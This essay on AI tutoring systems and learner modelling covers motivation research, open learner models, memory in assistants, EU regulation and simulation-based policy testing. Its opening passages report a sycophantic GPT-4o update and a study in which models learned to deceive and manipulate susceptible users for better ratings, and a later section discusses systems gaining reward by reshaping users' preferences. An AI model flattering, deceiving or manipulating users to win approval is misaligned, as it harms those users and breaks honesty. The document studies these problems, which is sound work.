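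Training a model on users' approval can also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had become too agreeable and praised even bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had gone ahead with the release partly because users who tried the new version in early tests seemed to like it.

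This resembles the mixed agent's failure because a popular proxy outweighed a better measure in the same reward. The cause is less clear here, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking travel, and presented the results at a machine learning conference in 2025. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings, for instance by encouraging a harmful habit that the user wanted to hear defended. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else properly. An average satisfaction score, or a spot check of a few dozen conversations,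 would probably not have revealed the manipulation.

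## Influencing what learners want

A system that maximises approval can get more of it by doing better work or by changing the people who give it. Tutoring systems also change people in ways other than teaching them skills. They can influence what a learner does, such as opening the app, and the goal a learner pursues in a task, such as understanding a problem or keeping a clean record. They can also influence what a learner values or hopes to become, for instance by getting someone who avoided mathematics to like it. Developers can easily count visits to an app, but a change in values is much harder to measure, and extra visits are poor evidence of one.

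### Learning goals and performance goals

A student with a learning goal wants to understand something or get better at it, so they might choose a hard problem and accept some mistakes. If they have a performance goal instead, they want to do well at it and might choose a problem they can already solve.

Several researchers had suspected that performance goals lead students to game the system, since copying the last hint is a quick way to get problems right. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 102 students aged about 12 to 14, who used a Cognitive Tutor for two class periods. The students answered a questionnaire about, for example, whether they would prefer easy problems, problems that let them show they were smart, or problems that taught them a lot. They counted as having performance goals if they gave a performance-oriented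 answer to both questions of this type. A detector estimated how often each student gamed in the harmful way.

The correlation between performance goals and harmful gaming was 0.00. Students who felt anxious about the tutor didn't game more either. Those who gamed liked computers and the tutor slightly less than other students (correlations of −0.19 and −0.20). Students with performance goals worked more slowly, typically taking 4.9 seconds per step instead of 4.4, and made somewhat fewer errors. They finished about as many steps as the others, and their post-test scores did not differ significantly.

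This is good evidence against a strong link, but with only 102 students, a true correlation of up to about 0.2 in either direction could easily produce a result of zero. The study therefore can't rule out that performance goals matter as much as disliking the tutor seems to. The results for disliking were borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.04), and the researchers made about ten such comparisons, so one of these results could be due to chance.

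Baker and colleagues suggest that students with performance goals were trying to succeed minute by minute, by avoiding errors and keeping the tutor's skill bars rising. If so, the tutor's display partly determines what these students count as doing well, and they might have hurried if it had shown the number of problems they had finished. This is only a guess, because the study didn't vary the display. The researchers also think that working with students' own goals may help more than trying to give everyone learning goals.

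### Points, streaks and reminders

Many learning apps set goals for their users. Duolingo, a language app launched in 2012, gives its users points, badges and streaks, as *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (2022) describes. Points reward the amount of work a learner does. A streak counts the consecutive days or weeks in which a learner has done some work, so it rewards regularity, and the learner has more to lose as it grows. A reminder brings the task to mind without adding a reward.

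*Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons why streaks might work. Keeping a streak can become a goal in itself, people dislike losing what they have built up, and a simple rule makes decisions easier. Companies disagree about whether streaks are good for learners. Duolingo makes them a central feature, while Khan Academy dropped them because circumstances beyond students' control could break a streak and discourage them.

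The researchers tested streaks on 60,000 Peruvian children in grades four to six who had used a free mathematics app the year before. For six weeks of the 2022 summer break, the app offered 30 exercises a week, which no school required. Some children got no messages, and some got a general reminder every Monday. Others got the Monday reminder and a Thursday message. For some of these children, the Thursday message was personal: it urged them to do the week's exercises or congratulated them on finishing. For the rest, it encouraged them to extend their streak or start a new one. The table adds the estimated effects to the figures for children who got no messages:

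| Messages | Used the app at least once | Share of weeks used, among those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| General reminder | 6.7% | 34.2% |
| General and personal reminders | 9.1% | 38.6% |
| General reminder and streak message | 8.1% | 41.1% |

Personal reminders got more children to start using the app, while streak messages brought them back more often. This is expected, because only a child who has started has a streak to lose. The difference in return visits was small. Among children who used the app, those who got streak messages used it in about 2.5 of the six weeks, compared with 2.3 for those who got personal reminders and 1.9 for those who got no messages. This comparison is imperfect because the messages also affected which children started. Both kinds of Thursday message raised the number of completed exercises by similar amounts. The researchers found no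 sign that broken streaks discouraged children.

The app also gave a mathematics test in the week after the messages ended. Children who had received streak messages scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had received no messages. But only about 1,500 of the 60,000 took the test, and streak messages made children more likely to take it. The streak group's scores also didn't differ significantly from those of children who got other messages. The typical child in the streak group probably didn't benefit, since more than nine in ten never opened the app during the six weeks.

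The extra visits came mostly on days when messages arrived, so the messages probably prompted children to practise without making them want to practise more. The researchers had no data on whether the children kept using the app afterwards.

People may also return to an app because it teaches them better. *Large-scale randomized experiment reveals machine learning helps people learn and remember* (Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with thousands of users of a learning app, in which an algorithm chose the material for some users' study sessions. These users remembered the material about 67 per cent longer than users whose sessions followed one of two simpler methods, and were about 50 per cent more likely to return within four to seven days. A developer who sees only the return visits can't tell whether users are learning more or just protecting a streak.

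### Rewards and interest

Psychologists have worried since the 1970s that rewards can weaken people's interest in an activity. In a typical experiment, some people get a reward for doing something enjoyable, such as solving puzzles, and others get none. The experimenters then stop the rewards, let everyone choose what to do, and measure how long each person continues the activity. If the rewarded people stop sooner, the reward seems to have weakened their interest. One explanation is that they have come to see the reward as their reason for doing the activity. Another is that rewards make people feel controlled.

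*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in an activity reduced the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Rewards for taking part and for completion also reduced how interesting people said the activity was, but by less (0.15 and 0.17).

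Other psychologists disagreed. Cameron and Pierce had concluded in 1994 that the effect was minimal and hardly mattered for education policy. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic rewards and intrinsic motivation in education*, called that analysis seriously flawed. Cameron and others published another analysis that year, in which rewards for good performance either increased interest or made no difference. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014) reports that there had been nine meta-analyses of the question.

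Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, combined 142 experiments and mostly sided with Deci, Koestner and Ryan. The table gives the effects on what people freely chose to do, in standard deviations, with a possible equivalent in a learning app:

| Type of reward | Effect on free choice | Possible equivalent in an app |
|---|---|---|
| For doing the activity | −0.42 | Points for time spent |
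| For completing it | −0.48 | Points for each finished exercise |
| For doing it well | −0.24 | A badge for a high score |
| Unexpected | −0.04 (not significant) | A surprise gift |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | Praise for a good solution |

An effect of −0.48 means that the average person who had been rewarded spent less time on the activity than about 68 per cent of those who hadn't. But rewards had little overall effect on how interesting people said the activity was, and rewards for doing it well raised reported interest slightly (0.11). People may therefore stop doing something without liking it any less, perhaps because it seems less attractive without the reward.

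The experiments also provide little evidence about children who dislike the work from the start. A child who avoids fractions has little interest to lose, whereas the early experiments used activities that people already enjoyed, and one included only the roughly half of nursery children who had shown the most interest in drawing. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* also points out that virtually all of the experiments used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing.

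For such a child, a reward might even create interest. Bardach and Murayama, in *The role of rewards in motivation*, propose that students who start learning for a prize may come to find learning rewarding in itself. As they learn more, they notice new questions, see more value in the subject and feel more capable, which encourages them to continue. Once this process has started, further prizes could interfere with it. This would explain why both sides have found supporting evidence, but Bardach and Murayama say the theory needs more research. A tutor that followed it would also have to detect when a student had become interested, which would probably be hard, judging by the boredom detectors described earlier.

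A large experiment in India gives their idea some support. Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, studied 9,337 children from 138 schools who used an app to learn to read English. In about half the schools, the children entered a contest in which the 1,000 who read the most stories won a set of books. During the contest, these children read an average of 3.1 stories, compared with 2.1 in the other schools. In the twelve weeks after it ended, they still read 75 per cent more.

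The contest therefore doesn't seem to have put children off reading. But 75 per cent more means 0.7 stories in twelve weeks instead of 0.4, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.57 stories. Messages about the contest may also have made families more aware of the app. The researchers measured how much the children used the app, not how well they learned to read.

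### Forecasts and course recommendations

A system can also influence what students think they can become, by forecasting their results or recommending courses that suit them. A forecast can change the result it predicts. Suppose 60 of 100 students would pass a statistics course without a forecast, but a system tells each of them they have a 40 per cent chance. If the forecast discourages 20 of those 60 and they drop out, 40 pass and the forecast looks accurate. If it makes 20 more students work hard enough to pass, 80 pass and the forecast looks wrong, even though it helped.

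A school therefore can't judge from a forecast's accuracy whether the forecast helped students or harmed them. To find out, it would have to withhold the forecast from a random half of the students, then compare the two halves' results, dropout rates and plans for further study.

A system that never recommends physics to students with low mathematics scores will get little data that could prove it wrong, just like a tutor that stops setting problems too early. Some of these students may also conclude that they are not the kind of people who do physics.

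Recommender systems for videos and posts usually learn to maximise engagement, such as clicks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system that plans ahead can therefore earn more reward by giving users tastes that lead to more clicks. A course recommender rewarded for students' satisfaction could similarly gain by lowering their ambitions, since modest ambitions are easier to satisfy. This is a theoretical argument about incentives, not a measurement of how much real systems change people.

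### Open and covert persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that a chatbot can have large effects on people's views when it argues openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster.

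Covert persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's attitudes by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

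The result is reassuring about chatbots that occasionally slip arguments into other conversations, but less so about tutors. The covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, while a tutor may spend months on one subject with the same student. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla also argue that chatbots pose less of a risk than earlier experiments suggest, because they can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That argument applies less to tutors, because a school can require its students to use one.

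### Old preferences, new preferences or neither

If a tutor changes what a student wants, someone has to decide whether the change was a success. The Markov decision process, described in the previous section, doesn't help because it uses a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend it by giving the person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the system's actions move the person between these states. The same policy can then be the best one under one reward function and a bad one under another.

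Suppose a student called Ana finds mathematics tedious. A week of it is worth −2 to her, and a week without it is worth 0. After three weeks with a good tutor she comes to like it, and from then on she values a week of mathematics at +3. The value of a ten-week course depends on which of her preferences we use:

| Preferences used to judge the course | Value of the course | Value of no course |
|---|---|---|
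| Those she started with | 10 × −2 = −20 | 0 |
| Those she has in each week | 3 × −2 + 7 × 3 = 15 | 0 |
| Those she ends with | 10 × 3 = 30 | 0 |

The tutor should have left Ana alone, judging by her original preferences. This seems wrong, since a large part of education is giving people interests they didn't have before. But the numbers would be the same if the system had spent ten weeks turning Ana into a conspiracy theorist who was glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that formal analysis alone may not be able to identify the right standard. Most of us approve of the mathematics course because we think mathematics is worth liking, and that judgement doesn't come from Ana's preferences.

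Each standard in the table also gives a system bad incentives. A system judged by Ana's original preferences would gain by preserving them. If she started out loving mathematics and later became more interested in history, it would gain by steering her back to mathematics. A system judged by her preferences in each week would gain by making her easy to please. Using her final preferences is riskier still, because her earlier objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models, on ratings people give after the model replies, which can reward flattery.

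Making the system plan less far ahead reduces some of these incentives. Judged by Ana's preferences in each week, the mathematics course loses 6 points over the first three weeks and shows a net gain only in the sixth. A tutor that planned only five weeks ahead would gain nothing by starting it. The same limit would discourage any manipulation that took as long to produce a gain, but it would also rule out much good teaching. It wouldn't prevent influence that produces a gain at once and does harm later, such as clickbait, which gets clicks today but loses the user's trust.

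Another option is to use the preferences Ana would have developed without the tutor. She might have come to like mathematics anyway, but if not, this standard also rejects the course, so the tutor can't improve on what would have happened without it. The most cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues consider allows the system to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could have. The course fails this test because it scores −20 under Ana's original preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule often permits only inaction, and that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant.

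The remaining option is to choose a standard that doesn't depend on what the person wants at a given time. A school curriculum works roughly like this, since children have to learn mathematics whether they want to or not. Such a standard can justify Ana's course and rule out the conspiracy theories, but someone has to choose it, and that person may choose badly.

It might help to consider what learners wish they wanted. Ana may dislike mathematics but wish she liked it, perhaps because she wants to be an engineer. A tutor that got her interested would then be satisfying a wish she already had. Carroll and colleagues note that the reward functions in their model can't directly express such wishes, because they don't rate the change from one set of preferences to another. If they did, they could also distinguish between ways of changing someone. Ana might be happy to come to like mathematics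 by solving interesting problems but object to being flattered into it. Considering such wishes won't settle every case, because many 12-year-olds don't care whether they like mathematics.

Developers could at least ask students what they want before they start, and check what they choose to do after the lessons, points and messages have stopped. Students' approval while using a system is weaker evidence, because the system may have produced that approval. The reward experiments measured what participants chose to do shortly after the reward ended, and Agrawal and colleagues measured this over several months.

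## Who controls the model and the next step

Asking students what they want gives them some say in a tutor's aims, but not in how it estimates what they know or chooses what they do next. The tutor does both many times an hour, and researchers have run experiments on giving students control over them.

### The autonomy argument

The worry about systems that model people can be put as three premises:

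1. The system keeps a picture of the person that the person can't see.
2. It uses the picture to decide what the person gets next.
3. What the person gets next influences the choices they make later.

If all three are true, the system steers the person in ways they can't check or dispute, even if nobody intended this. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI can reduce people's control over their future even when it does only what they want, because its recommendations change what they want and narrow the options they consider. In the paper's simulations, AI systems that could affect people's values drastically changed those people's goals, even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. The paper is about superhuman AI and represents people as simple programs, but tutoring systems offer a way to check the premises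 on real people.

The first premise is only partly true of tutors. The Cognitive Tutors show students their skill estimates as a row of bars, but they don't show the guess and slip rates behind those estimates, and a student may never find out that a detector has labelled them as gaming. Long and Aleven (2013) report in *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model* that, according to their earlier interviews and surveys, experienced users looked at the bars quite often but didn't actively use them to judge their own learning.

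The second premise holds for any tutor with a mastery threshold. It holds less often for language model tutors. Adak and colleagues found few that base their next action on a learner model.

The third premise has the least direct evidence. Later enrolment in academic mathematics among the first Pittsburgh algebra students suggests that the tutor influenced their choices, but most people would say this influence gave them more options.

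The argument therefore also needs the premise that the influence is bad or that the person would object to it if they knew. Developers can't rule out either, but they can let students see the tutor's estimates about them, dispute those estimates, or overrule its choice of the next step. These powers are separate, so a student might correct an estimate while the tutor still picks the problems, or pick every problem without seeing an estimate.

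### Displaying, challenging and negotiating

An open learner model is one that the learner can see and, in some designs, question or change. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) distinguishes models that users can only inspect, models that they work out together with the system, and models that they can edit at will. A review by Bodily, Kay and colleagues found that 81 per cent of papers on open learner models involved interactive ones, compared with 31 per cent of papers on dashboards that display data about learning.

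Conati and colleagues also describe a system by Mabbott and Bull in which students can challenge the system's estimate of their skill level. A student proposes a different level, and the system responds with its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggest a misconception. If the student still disagrees, the system asks targeted questions, and the estimate can change only if the student answers them well.

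Negotiation goes further by including the learner's opinion in the model. *Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008) describes CALMsystem, built for science pupils aged 10 and 11. It stores two ratings for every topic, one from the pupil and one calculated from the pupil's answers to multiple-choice questions. Both appear as "low", "moderate", "good" or "high", with matching smiley faces. If the ratings differ, either the pupil or a chatbot can start a discussion.

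In one such discussion, a pupil rated their knowledge of evaporation as moderate, but the system rated it as low. When the pupil asked why, the chatbot replied that they had got three out of four questions wrong. The pupil asked for more questions and got two right. The system then raised its rating to good, and the pupil raised theirs to match.

The system's rating comes from a short formula:

new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × result

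The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *w* is the weight of the latest answer. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the pupil's score starts at 0.20, which counts as low because it is below 0.25. The first right answer raises the score to 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 = 0.44. The second raises it to 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 = 0.61, which counts as good because it is between 0.50 and 0.75.

Judging by the system's later rating, the pupil was right to object, but the evidence was weak. The pupil had answered only three of six questions correctly, and the rating was good because the formula gives recent answers more weight. The formula also doesn't account for lucky guesses, so two of them would have settled the disagreement in the pupil's favor too.

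Sometimes the learner and the system still disagree about a rating, and designers have handled this differently. Mr Collins, a negotiated model from the 1990s, kept both ratings. A later system, xOLM, accepted the learner's challenge, while EER-Tutor, a tutor for database design, let the system decide. The right rule probably depends on what the rating controls. If it only affects the next practice problem, a mistaken claim wastes a few minutes, so the tutor might as well accept it. A student who wants to skip a whole unit should probably answer some questions first.

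### Whether opening the model helped

Kerly and Bull tested CALMsystem with 25 pupils, who used it for two hours in total over two sessions. About half could negotiate over the model with the chatbot, and the others could only look at it and change their own ratings. At first, pupils and system disagreed on an average of 3.9 of the six topics. That average fell by 3.2 among pupils who could negotiate and by 1.5 among the others. Every pupil who could negotiate ended with fewer disagreements, while at least one of the others ended with three more.

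Kerly and Bull measured how much more the pupils came to agree with the system, and they treat this as an improvement in self-assessment. By that measure, a pupil who gave in to a wrong rating would count as having become more accurate. The chatbot also pushed for agreement by raising the differences itself and listing "change your belief so that you agree with me" as the first option on its menu. The pupils took no separate test to check whose ratings were more accurate. The smaller improvement, among those who only looked, is statistically significant only on a one-sided test.

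Long and Aleven separately tested the effects of seeing the learner model and choosing the level of the next problem. The 62 seventh-graders in their experiment, at a school in Pittsburgh, used a tutor for linear equations for five class periods. Half saw an open learner model. After each problem, they rated their own skills before the model's bars appeared and moved to their new positions. Separately, half of the students could choose the level of their next problem. The analysis covers the 56 students who finished all the levels.

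Students who saw the model scored significantly higher on the post-test overall. Long and Aleven describe theirs as the first experiment, as far as they knew, to show that an open learner model improves learning from a tutor. An earlier one by Hartley and Mitrovic had found no significant effect. But the average scores are less impressive when set beside those from the pre-test:

| | Model shown, before | Model shown, after | Model hidden, before | Model hidden, after |
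|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving equations | 50% | 70% | 42% | 63% |
| Questions about concepts | 48% | 53% | 41% | 41% |

Both groups improved by about 20 points at solving equations, the skill the tutor taught. Their test scores differed significantly only on the questions about concepts, and about half of that gap existed before the lessons. Those questions were also true-or-false, so a student who guessed every answer would average 50 per cent. The students who saw the model may have learned a little more, but this is weak evidence. If they did, the cause may have been rating themselves after every problem, which the other students weren't asked to do. Seeing the model did not make students' judgements of their own ability significantly more accurate.

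A second, larger experiment did not confirm the overall benefit. *Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2017) reports that the model improved learning only when students also had some control over which problems they did. A plausible explanation is that students get more use from information about their skills when they have a decision to base on it. This still needs to be tested directly, because the researchers had predicted separate benefits from the model and from choice, and found neither.

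Showing people a system's model of them may help more when it includes things they can't easily observe. Conati and colleagues describe TARDIS, which uses virtual recruiters to coach young people who are unemployed, or at risk of unemployment, for job interviews. It estimates qualities such as the energy in a person's voice from sensor data. In a trial with 28 young people, the half who saw these estimates improved significantly in key interview behaviours. Most people don't know how they come across in an interview, whereas an algebra student already sees which steps turn green.

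Conati and colleagues report that in Mabbott and Bull's study, the version of the model that students could edit freely was the least popular. The students doubted their own judgement and expected guidance from the system. Conati and colleagues point out that this evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that an edit button alone won't make students feel in control.

These experiments also don't show whether students would inflate their scores. Pupils had little reason to do so in CALMsystem, because it wasn't attached to a tutor and their rating could not overwrite the system's. A student who clicks through hints to finish early would presumably also claim to have a skill to skip practicing it. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to let students shorten their work by editing their scores, then test them on the skills they had claimed.

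### Why the tutor might know better

The main argument for system control is that learners often choose badly. Aleven and Koedinger (2000), in *Limitations of Student Control*, studied a geometry Cognitive Tutor that let students decide when to get help. Students tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, and then mostly ignored the general hints and focused on the most specific ones. They rarely opened the tutor's glossary of geometry rules.

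This is partly the gaming described earlier, but students who aren't trying to avoid work can make the same mistakes. To ask for help at the right time, a student has to notice that they don't understand, and those who understand least may be the worst at noticing.

Learners can also choose poor practice. In Atkinson's experiment with German vocabulary, people who chose which words to practice did clearly worse than those whose words the program chose. The program had an accurate enough model of how people forget individual words, and most people are bad at sensing when they are about to forget something.

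These results justify system control only where the system's model is good. Programs that choose among connected topics have rarely beaten a sensible fixed order, so there is less reason to let them overrule the student. The student also has information that the system lacks, such as whether the last three right answers were guesses or came from a friend. And Atkinson's learners did far better choosing for themselves than following a random order, so their judgement had some value.

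### Sharing control and learning to choose

Tutors can also share control with students. In Long and Aleven's equation tutor, the system decided which levels a student had mastered, and the student decided which of the remaining levels to work on next. All students had to finish every level, so nobody could avoid hard material. Students who could choose needed about 34 problems to finish, the others needed about 38, and the two groups' post-test scores were similar. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment gave no sign that limited choice is harmful, but it was small and could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

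Another approach is to hand over control gradually. Long and Aleven cite an experiment by Mitrovic and Martin in which the database tutor SQL-Tutor chose the problems at first and students chose them later. Weaker students learned this way, but not significantly more than when either the system or the student made all the choices.

Researchers have also tried to teach students to use help better. Ido Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) added a program to the geometry tutor that commented when students used the tutor's help badly, for example by rushing through hints or repeating errors without asking for one. Students' use of help improved, and the improvement lasted into the following month, when they were studying new material and the comments had stopped. But they did not learn more geometry than students who used the ordinary tutor.

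This result may mean that good help-seeking matters less for learning than researchers had assumed, which would fit the lack of a clear benefit from Murray and VanLehn's delayed hints. Alternatively, the students may have learned to follow the program's rules for using help without thinking harder about what the hints explained.

The result also shows that respecting a person's choice now is different from helping them choose well later. If a student always asks for the last hint, a tutor that gives it at once respects that choice. A tutor that makes the student try first overrides it, but may leave them better able to judge when they need help. A tutor that makes every decision for years neither respects students' choices nor gives them practice in choosing. Algebra test scores don't show which of these has happened. To find out, researchers have to return control to the students and observe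 what they do with it, as Roll and colleagues did.

How much weight each aim deserves depends on the person. Schools already override many of a 12-year-old's choices, usually on the grounds that the child will be freer as an adult. It's much harder to justify doing this to an adult who has asked an assistant for a plain answer, because even if they are choosing badly too, they haven't asked to be taught to choose better.

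### Profiles kept by AI assistants

AI assistants that remember their users raise the same questions, usually without a teacher who can correct the record. Developers have let users see part of that record. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, users could read a list of saved memories and delete them one by one. ChatGPT could also draw on details from past conversations beyond the saved list. Users could switch this off, but they had no complete list of what it had taken from those conversations. Deleting a conversation did not delete a memory saved from it, so users had to delete both. Anthropic introduced memory for its assistant Claude later that year, with a written summary that users could read and edit.

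In tutoring research terms, a list of saved memories is an editable model. Users can delete an entry without answering questions to prove it wrong. That seems right for facts such as where someone lives or what they eat, since the user knows these better than the assistant does. It is less obviously right for an estimate of how well someone understands statistics. There, an assistant could keep the user's opinion alongside its own estimate, as CALMsystem does.

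Editing the list doesn't guarantee that the assistant's behaviour will change. If a user deletes the note "beginner at programming" but keeps asking beginners' questions, the model can infer the same thing again from the next conversation. Even an explicit correction may not help, as Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found with stereotypes. The stored information may also have had no effect in the first place, as was true of most of what Borchers and Shou removed from their models' input.

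Other edits do take effect, as changing the label for the student's level did with Khanmigo. Chen and colleagues, who changed Llama 2's answers by altering its internal representation of the user, also built a dashboard that let people see and adjust the model's inferences about them. Users said they felt more in control and that the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. Adjusting these inferences changes the model's internal representation of the user, which deleting a line of stored text may not do.

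None of these experiments tested the delete buttons in commercial assistants. A developer could test them by asking the assistant the same questions many times with a memory stored, after deleting it, and in an account that never had it. If the answers after deletion still resembled those with the memory stored, rather than those from the account that never had it, the user would control which memories are listed but not whether they affect the assistant's answers.

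### What the EU will require in education

Some of this will become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act bans most inference of emotions in schools and classifies certain educational systems as high-risk. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide for education technology companies, lists four high-risk uses: deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, assessing what level of education suits them, and detecting cheating in tests. Evaluating learning includes cases where the results steer what a student learns next.

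The European Commission's examples suggest a narrower reading of that wording, which seems to describe every tutor with a mastery threshold. Its page *Education and vocational training* lists a personalised learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use the assistant's reports to help decide grades. It excludes a learning companion that adapts the material and pace for students with conditions such as dyslexia or autism, because the companion isn't intended for grading or assessment. It also excludes language apps that students use by choice and that lead to no qualification. A tutor that assesses skills only to pick the next problem falls between these examples. A general-purpose assistant that a student uses at home is probably not high-risk, even if it holds a more detailed profile of the student than the school's tutor does.

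Companies that supply high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the systems work, meet accuracy standards and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 26, a school that uses such a system must follow the instructions for using it, give competent staff the authority to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The school must also tell students if the system makes or assists with decisions about them. Public schools will generally also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Breaches of most of these rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

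None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational systems, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards by then. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A tutoring system that a state school buys next year could therefore have more than three years before it must comply.

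The Act will give students less than an open learner model does. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful, Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the decision's main elements and the system's role in it. A student could probably request one if a school placed them in a lower-level course on a tutoring system's advice, but probably not if the system gave them a tenth problem on fractions, even though a long series of such small decisions might have led to the placement. The article also doesn't give students the right to change the system's estimate by answering a few more questions, as the pupil in the evaporation dispute did.

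## Testing a tutor on simulated students and old data

A tutor that picks the next step for thousands of students can waste a lot of their time if its teaching policy is bad. Trials with real students are slow and expensive, and there are far more possible policies than anyone could try in classrooms. Developers therefore usually test a policy first on simulated students or on the records of past ones, and often that is the only test. The 2019 review of reinforcement learning described earlier found 34 papers that tried learned policies on real people, 19 that learned policies from old data without trying them on anyone, and at least 23 that used only simulated data.

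### Testing a policy on the model behind it

A developer can simulate students by fitting a learner model to old records and using it to generate new answers. The Bayesian model, for example, generates the answers of an imaginary student who learns, guesses and slips at the fitted rates. The policy picks a problem, the simulated student answers, and these steps repeat until the lesson ends.

The trouble starts when the developer has used the same model to find the policy. Suppose a lesson has time for four problems, and all past students got two easy ones followed by two hard ones. At the end, 60 per cent of them had learned the skill. At least two models fit this result:

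- Model A: each hard problem has a 30 per cent chance of teaching the skill, and each easy problem has a 10 per cent chance.
- Model B: hard problems teach the skill only to students who have a certain prerequisite, and easy problems teach only the prerequisite. A fifth of students have the prerequisite at the start. Each problem has a 50 per cent chance of teaching what it can teach.

Under Model A, the share of students who don't learn the skill is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 40 per cent, so 60 per cent learn it. Under Model B, 80 per cent of students have the prerequisite after the two easy problems, and three-quarters of those learn the skill from the two hard ones, which also makes 60 per cent. A developer who has only the final results can't tell which model is right.

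If the developer happens to use Model A, hard problems seem to teach three times as well as easy ones, so the best policy is to set four of them:

| Policy | Students who learn the skill, Model A | Students who learn the skill, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two easy, then two hard | 60% | 60% |
| Four hard | 76% | 19% |

The new policy looks like a clear improvement when tested on students simulated with Model A, but it would do very badly if real students learn as Model B describes. In that case, simulating a million students instead of a thousand would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Searching through many policies makes the problem worse, because the policy with the highest predicted score is often one whose score the model overestimates.

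This has happened with real tutors. According to the 2019 review, several policies that failed to help students had been tested in simulations with only one learner model, which had overestimated how well the policies would work.

### The Robust Evaluation Matrix

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill proposed a remedy in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017), which is to test each policy on several models that disagree about how people learn:

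1. Choose several plausible learner models of different kinds and fit each one to old data.
2. Run every policy on students simulated with every model, and record the average predicted test score.
3. Put the scores in a table with a row for each policy and a column for each model.
4. Compare the policies within each column, and trust a difference only if it holds across the columns.

The table for the four-problem lesson is a small matrix of this kind. Setting four hard problems does better than the alternatives in one column and much worse in the other, so the developer shouldn't trust that approach.

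Wang, Sahebi and Brusilovsky (2021), in *MOCHI*, filled in a larger matrix using data from 86 students in a Java programming course at the University of Pittsburgh. They simulated 1,000 students for each combination of policy and model. The models were the Bayesian one, deep knowledge tracing and another neural network, which keeps a separate memory for each concept. The table gives the predicted test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

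| Question the policy chooses next | Bayesian model | Deep knowledge tracing | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random one | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| The next in the course, or the same one after a wrong answer | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The one furthest from mastery | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| The one the student is most likely to get right | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| The one with the highest predicted benefit | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

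The policy in the last row uses the Bayesian model to predict which question will raise the final score most. It came first by a wide margin when the Bayesian model also simulated the students, but second when deep knowledge tracing simulated them and third when the memory network did.

No policy won in every column, so the matrix doesn't show which is best. Wang and colleagues count this as a weakness of the method, but it may be the right result, since data from 86 students might not justify any recommendation. They also object that the matrix did not confirm their expectation that the expert-designed course order would beat a random order, but nobody tested that expectation on students either.

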